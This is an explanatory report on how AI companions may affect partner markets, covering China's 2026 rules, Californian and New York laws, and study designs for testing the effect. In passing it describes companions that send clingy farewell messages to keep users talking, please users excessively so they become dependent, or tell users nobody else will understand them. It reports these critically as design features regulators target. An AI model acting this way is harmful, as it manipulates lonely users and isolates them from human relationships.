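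A company might object that users will go elsewhere if it makes its companion less satisfying, and there is good evidence that some do. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a University of Toronto study of people with companions on general-purpose chatbots, found that users whose companion changed after a model update tried to restore it with new instructions or moved it to another platform. The man who wanted explicit pictures went from one app to the next, while the woman who wore down DeepSeek's refusals didn't have to switch.

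A better companion design helps less if some of its users switch to a worse one. If half of the rehearsal product's users moved to the retention-driven product, 60 men and 36 women would withdraw in total, and the market would lose 32 couples. The redesign would then save 22 couples instead of 43, and it would save none only if everyone switched.

The objection is also weaker for some features than for others. People who read the clingiest farewell messages said they would be more likely to leave the app, so a company that dropped those messages might keep more customers. Users are much more likely to miss warmth, memory and sexual content, which do the most to raise the value of single life. A company can therefore remove the features that matter least to the forecast on its own, but removing the others would probably take a rule that applies to all its competitors.

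### China's ban on replacing social interaction

China has such a rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and five government departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, shows that the final version kept the draft's ban. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.

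Several other articles affect the design features described above:

- Article 8 forbids providers from pleasing users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.
- Article 14 forbids virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids prolonging the conversation to prevent it.

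Article 19 bans almost exactly the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found. Those messages add only seconds to each conversation, so enforcing the ban would protect users from manipulation without changing the partner market much. Most people would also never see the two-hour reminder. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged between 1 and 28 minutes a day, and even a woman who talks to her AI boyfriends for an hour every evening wouldn't reach two hours.

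Articles 8 and 10 come closest to addressing withdrawal, but both are hard to apply. Article 10 concerns a provider's goals, so a company whose users stop dating has not broken it if the company never aimed for that. Article 8 covers harm to a user's real relationships, but someone who has no partner and stops looking for one has no such relationship to harm. Officials might read Article 8 more broadly, as the measures allow.

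Officials will also lack the data to detect withdrawal. Providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a service or pass a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It has to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. The list does not mention users' sex or whether they are looking for a partner, the two facts a forecast needs most. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can stop the service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health has suffered. For a large company, a shutdown is a greater threat than the fine.

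Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the impact of China's draft measures on humanlike AI services would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The draft, announced in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), applied to products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version applies to "continuous" emotional interaction and exempts customer service, work assistants, education and research tools that do not involve it.

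General-purpose chatbots have still changed. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, planned to remove its tool for creating custom characters, and that Alibaba's Qwen had announced something similar. Removing these tools closes one of the easiest routes from a companion app to a general chatbot. Chinese companies' products for users abroad are unaffected because the measures apply only to services for the public in China.

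The measures do not ban romance between adults and AI, and they encourage companion services for older people and care services for children. Chen Liang, a law professor who supports the rules, expects companies to stop competing for users' time and develop healthier products. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, quoted this prediction weeks after the rules took effect.

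If the measures reduce withdrawal, they will probably affect young urban women most, since they are the main reported users of Chinese romance apps. In cities where educated single women outnumber educated single men, more women would compete for the same men. There would be more couples, but women who were already looking would face slightly worse terms.

### California and New York

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that American state legislatures have passed laws similar to China's on disclosure and user safety. The two countries' laws differ on withdrawal. Xin (辛, 2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the two countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and concludes that American law lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI, intervening only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and AI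 relationships as a matter for society.

California's SB 243, as legislators passed it in 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Providers must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Providers must also tell users that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

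| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing human relationships | Providers may not aim for it or cause dependence that harms real relationships | No rule | No rule |
| Leaving a conversation | Service must stop when asked | No rule | No rule |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for everyone |
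| Self-harm | Provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact | Provider must have a procedure | Provider must detect it and refer the user |
| Minors | No virtual partners | No sexually explicit images | No separate rule |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | Yes | Yes, if users could be misled | Yes |

Both states protect adults who are not in crisis mainly through disclosure, which is unlikely to change how many of them stop dating. People in the loneliness experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot and still felt better. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants also knew, and one who was reminded mid-conversation found it painful but did not decide to look for a girlfriend. Neither law would prevent a companion from telling an adult that nobody else will ever understand them.

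## How to test the forecast

The forecast assumes that companions change partner markets in roughly the way that wars, prison and the preference for sons did. Nobody has checked this assumption, and it could be wrong in several ways that need different tests.

### Where the comparison with past markets can fail

Wars and the one-child policy took men or women out of partner markets whether or not they wanted a partner. But people choose to use AI companions, so those who withdraw from dating are likely to be the least interested in it or the least successful at it. They can also withdraw only partly, and can return quickly by reopening a dating app.

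People who use AI companions already differ from non-users before they start. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes typical users of the companion app Replika as people who want to be more social, have few offline friends, live in small towns or are going through hard times. Adjusting a survey for age, sex and income would miss most of these differences.

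Results for provinces need not hold for the people in them, as the Stockholm crime records showed. With companions, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of applying results for individuals to a whole town. In the balanced market used earlier, 667 couples form when all 1,000 men take part. Suppose 100 of the men withdraw to use companions. None of the 100 finds a partner, while 70 per cent of the other men do, so comparing users with non-users suggests that companions reduce the number of couples by 70. The real reduction is 36, because other men pair up with some of the women those 100 would have met. A trial that randomly gives companions to individuals has the same fault if both groups live in one town.

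In past imbalances, the people missing from the partner market were also mostly of one sex, whereas both men and women use AI companions. If 100 men and 100 women withdrew, the matching rule predicts 600 couples, 67 fewer than before, while the operational sex ratio stays at 100. Evidence from sex ratios cannot test that forecast because the ratio would not change.

### Dating sites and apps as the nearest precedent

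Of the earlier technologies that economists have studied for their effects on couples, dating sites and apps are the most similar to AI companions. Unlike companions, they help people find partners, but both can make people pickier and make a bad relationship easier to leave.

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, measured the use of dating websites and apps in each US county. For websites, they had the browsing records of 45,000 to 100,000 households a year from 2002 to 2013. For apps, they had phone records from 2017 to 2023, leaving out the two worst pandemic years. They then looked at marriages and divorces a year later.

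A county with many single people will have heavy dating-app use and may have few weddings, even if the apps have no effect. To account for this, the researchers predicted each county's use from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away, because apps become more useful when people nearby join them. They assumed that other changes in those counties do not affect local weddings.

| 1 per cent more use of | Marriages, next year | Divorces, next year | Gonorrhoea, same year |
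|---|---|---|---|
| Dating websites, 2002–2013 | No clear change | +0.50% | −0.44% |
| Dating apps, 2017–2023 | −0.40% | −0.33% | −0.84% |

Taken literally, the app estimate means that doubling a county's use would cut its marriages by about a quarter. That is as large as the whole fall in the US marriage rate between 2000 and 2023, so the estimate is probably too high, though its direction is more believable. The researchers predict a county's use from use in nearby counties, and they warn that this predictor may be weak. On one standard test it scores about 2.6 for marriages in the app period, and economists usually want at least 10. When they used randomly chosen counties instead of nearby ones, the effects disappeared, which supports the method. But without the predictor, they found no significant link between use and either marriage or divorce.

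Their explanation for the rise in divorce resembles case B. Websites gave married people a better outside option, and the rise came from users over 35, who were more likely to be married already. Among people under 35, heavier website use was associated with more marriages. Apps let people easily look through many more profiles, which gave them more reason to keep searching than to settle. These two generations of the same technology moved divorce in opposite directions, so the companions of 2030 may not affect couples as today's do.

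The gonorrhoea column suggests a quick way to check whether people are withdrawing from dating. Ershov and colleagues think infections may have fallen because people met less often in person. Marriage rates take years to respond, but infections show up within weeks, and US health authorities publish them by county. If many people in a county stopped dating because of AI companions, infections should fall there before marriages do. Changes in testing would make the counts harder to interpret, as they did during the pandemic.

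### Tinder among students

*The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) uses Tinder's early marketing to fraternities and sororities, the student social clubs at American colleges, as a natural experiment. In 2013 a student who promoted the app at Tufts University estimated that 80 per cent of fraternity and sorority members there used it, compared with 40 per cent of all undergraduates. The researchers used about 1.1 million survey responses from 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019 to compare how members and other students at the same college changed after Tinder's full launch in the summer of 2013.

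Compared with other students, members had 0.22 more sexual partners a year and were 3.1 percentage points more likely to have had sex in the past year. Both changes are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Neither the share living with a partner nor the share reporting relationship problems changed. Members' mental health improved very slightly.

The share of members reporting sexual assault also rose by 2 percentage points, from an average of 8.7 per cent. If this happened because students met more people, companions might reduce sexual assault by leading some people to meet fewer. This inference relies on a technology with the opposite effect on dating, and it does not account for what users might learn from a companion.

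The study's result also depended on whether it compared groups of students or whole colleges. Members and other students date each other, so Tinder could affect both groups. Büyükeren and colleagues therefore also compared colleges with many members to colleges with few. At colleges with many, students outside the clubs became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder arrived. Moving a college from the 25th percentile of Tinder use to the median raised the share of students living with a partner by about 2.1 percentage points. The first comparison alone would have suggested that Tinder had no effect on couples.

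### How large a study would have to be

By July 2022 about 42 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used Tinder, well above the share of young adults who had ever chatted with a simulated partner in 2025. Tinder was built to bring couples together, and it changed the share of students living with a partner by between zero and about two percentage points. A study of companions should therefore be able to detect a change of two points. Under the matching rule, a fall that large in the share of people with a partner would require about 4 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women to withdraw from the partner market.

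The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a partner at the end. The 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Suppose 40 per cent of singles who are looking find a partner within three years, roughly what a 15 per cent chance each year implies.

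| What the study compares | Shares with a partner | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Companion users and non-users, if companions cost five points | 40% and 35% | 1,500 |
| The same, if companions cost two points | 40% and 38% | 9,300 |
| People offered a companion and people not offered one, if half of those offered use it | 40% and 39% | 37,500 |
| Two general populations, if one person in ten uses a companion in one and nobody does in the other | 40% and 39.8% | 940,000 |

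The last two rows also assume that a companion makes its user's outcome two points worse. Dropouts further increase the number of people a trial must recruit. Zhang and colleagues lost 63 per cent of their Character.AI users within a year. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 50,000 people to finish with the 18,600 that the second row requires. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. If users who find a partner lose interest in answering questions about chatbots, the companion group will look lonelier than it is, and a two-point bias would be enough to produce the whole result.

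### Services that changed overnight

When a company suddenly removes an AI companion, users lose it for reasons unrelated to their own dating lives. Researchers can then see whether those users go back to looking for a partner.

Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Companions that used to flirt back now changed the subject. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later, unrelated update. The researchers say they cannot prove that the removal caused the shift.

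The episode provides much less evidence about partner markets. The researchers studied posts rather than dating, and people who post are probably among the most attached. The company let existing users have the feature back on 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order. Even if every user had immediately started looking for a partner, with a 15 per cent chance of success per year, only about 2 per cent would have found one by then.

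Users who lose a companion feature may also not turn to dating. *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika. Many blamed the developers and saw their companion as a fellow victim, which seemed to strengthen the bond. The sample was small, mostly male, and recruited from Replika communities, but the survey shows that a relationship can continue after a feature is removed.

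Researchers could learn more from such events by measuring daily sign-ups to dating apps. They would need an interrupted time series, which separates an immediate jump after an event from a change in the trend. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses this method to study a forum for people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but it measures what users wrote and felt, not whether they dated.

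Character.AI's age limit allows a cleaner comparison. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, after a period of shrinking daily limits. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over, who are alike in most other ways. But a user aged 17 and a half loses access for only six months, and few people that age are about to marry, so the comparison could show changes in dating but not in marriage. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), young people can easily sign up with a false age, so some under-18s may keep access. Age checks can also drive away people a study would want to keep. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) stopped using a platform because it asked to verify their face.

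The company's bankruptcy looked likely to test the forecast through a full closure. On 12 October, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said that it would wind the service down if no buyer would keep it running. A buyer then won the auction, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. If the sale goes through, only users under 18 will lose anything abruptly, because the buyer will not receive their accounts. Even a closure would have been an imperfect test, because users had weeks to move elsewhere.

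The largest sudden change so far came in China in July 2026, when large companies pulled their companion apps because of the new rules, as Stanciuc reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026). Weeks later, some users still felt an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). If companions had been keeping young urban women from dating, marriages should rise from 2027, especially among young women in the cities where the apps were popular.

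A rise in China's total number of marriages would prove little, because that number already varies widely from year to year and the rules took effect everywhere on the same day, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. Many users had also already left the main apps for general-purpose chatbots. A better test would compare users of apps that closed with users of similar apps that stayed open, since adults lost their companions through decisions that differed between companies. Researchers would need to have found both groups soon after July, before users forgot how much they had been dating.

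### Launches that reach places at different times

Researchers could treat Norway's broadband programme as an experiment because it reached different places in different years. If an AI companion launched in some countries before others, they could make the same comparison, using the later countries to estimate what would have happened without it.

Büyükeren and colleagues considered comparing colleges by when Tinder reached them, but found this unworkable. The company had promoted the app at some colleges first, but the researchers could not obtain the dates, and anyone with a smartphone could download it anywhere. Comparing countries by when AI companions arrived would be difficult too, because a new chatbot usually reaches most countries at once. Where it arrives late, the reason is often a law or a small market, which may be connected with marriage. There are also few countries to compare,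 so one unusual country can decide the result.

A company could learn more by releasing a new companion feature city by city in random order, because this would capture effects on non-users as well as users, which a trial of individuals cannot. It would need more people than a trial of individuals, because people in the same city resemble each other. If a study surveyed 200 people in each city and 1 per cent of the variation lay between cities, detecting a two-point change would require about 140 cities in each group. Users could also hide their location, and the company would have to publish results that might embarrass it.

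### Long trials and panels of single people

Researchers can ask existing users to stop for a time, as a Stanford team did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial.

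The trial does not measure the effect of companions, because 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. It also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone in love with a companion would probably refuse, so a similar trial of romantic users would miss the people most likely to have withdrawn from dating. The trial lasted two weeks, which is too short to find a partner. Two or three years would be long enough, but few people would stay away from AI for that long, and participants given a companion might abandon it for a newer one.

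Measuring withdrawal requires a panel study that follows single people. Such a study is cheaper than a trial because participants choose which AI companions to use, if any. If it covered men and women in the same towns, it would also measure the operational sex ratio directly, which official statistics do not.

Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people but not about looking for a partner. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* criticises the strongest studies of whether AI replaces human contact for having no comparison group without AI. A panel study should therefore include singles who never use AI companions, though users would still have differed from them before they started. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported both more confidence about future relationships and less patience with a partner's limits. Two large effects in opposite directions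 could average out to zero, so researchers would have to report them separately.

### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

The table assumes a market that starts near balance. The last column lists findings that would count against the forecast whichever sex withdrew.

| Outcome | Mainly men withdraw | Mainly women withdraw | Companions only supplement | Would count against the forecast |
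|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Similar or less fighting between men; fewer women living with a violent partner, because there are fewer couples | More theft and violence by single men, especially where women are already scarce | No change | Violence rises with companion use where the numbers looking and without a partner have not changed |
| Family formation | Fewer couples; men still looking find partners more easily, women less easily | Fewer couples; women still looking find partners more easily, men less easily | The same number of couples, or slightly more | Couples fall just as fast where few people use companions |
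| Bargaining power | Wives do more paid work and husbands less | Wives do less paid work and husbands more | No change, if people enjoy a companion as much in a couple as alone | Couples divide work as before, years after the operational sex ratio has clearly moved |
| Wellbeing | More women single against their wishes, and lonelier | More men single against their wishes, and more depressed after 30 | Brief relief for users, no change for others | Non-users fare equally well in towns with heavy and light withdrawal |

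The second row separates the explanations best, but only if researchers know who is looking, because the total number of singles doesn't show which sex withdrew. If 100 of 1,000 men withdraw, 70 per cent of the men still looking and 63 per cent of the women find a partner. Researchers could detect that gap with about 700 people of each sex. If only 10 men withdraw, the gap shrinks to less than one percentage point, and researchers would need nearly 80,000 of each.

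Violence is the weakest test of the forecast. Theories of violence predict different effects when men withdraw from the partner market, so between them they could explain a small rise, a small fall or no change. The violence forecast is useful only if the forecaster states in advance how much more often unpartnered men offend than partnered men, and whether having an AI companion changes that.

The forecast also implies an order of events, in which companion use rises first, people then send fewer messages and go on fewer dates, and marriages and births fall only later. If marriages fall in a town before its single people have cut back on dating, companions did not cause the fall by drawing people out of the partner market.
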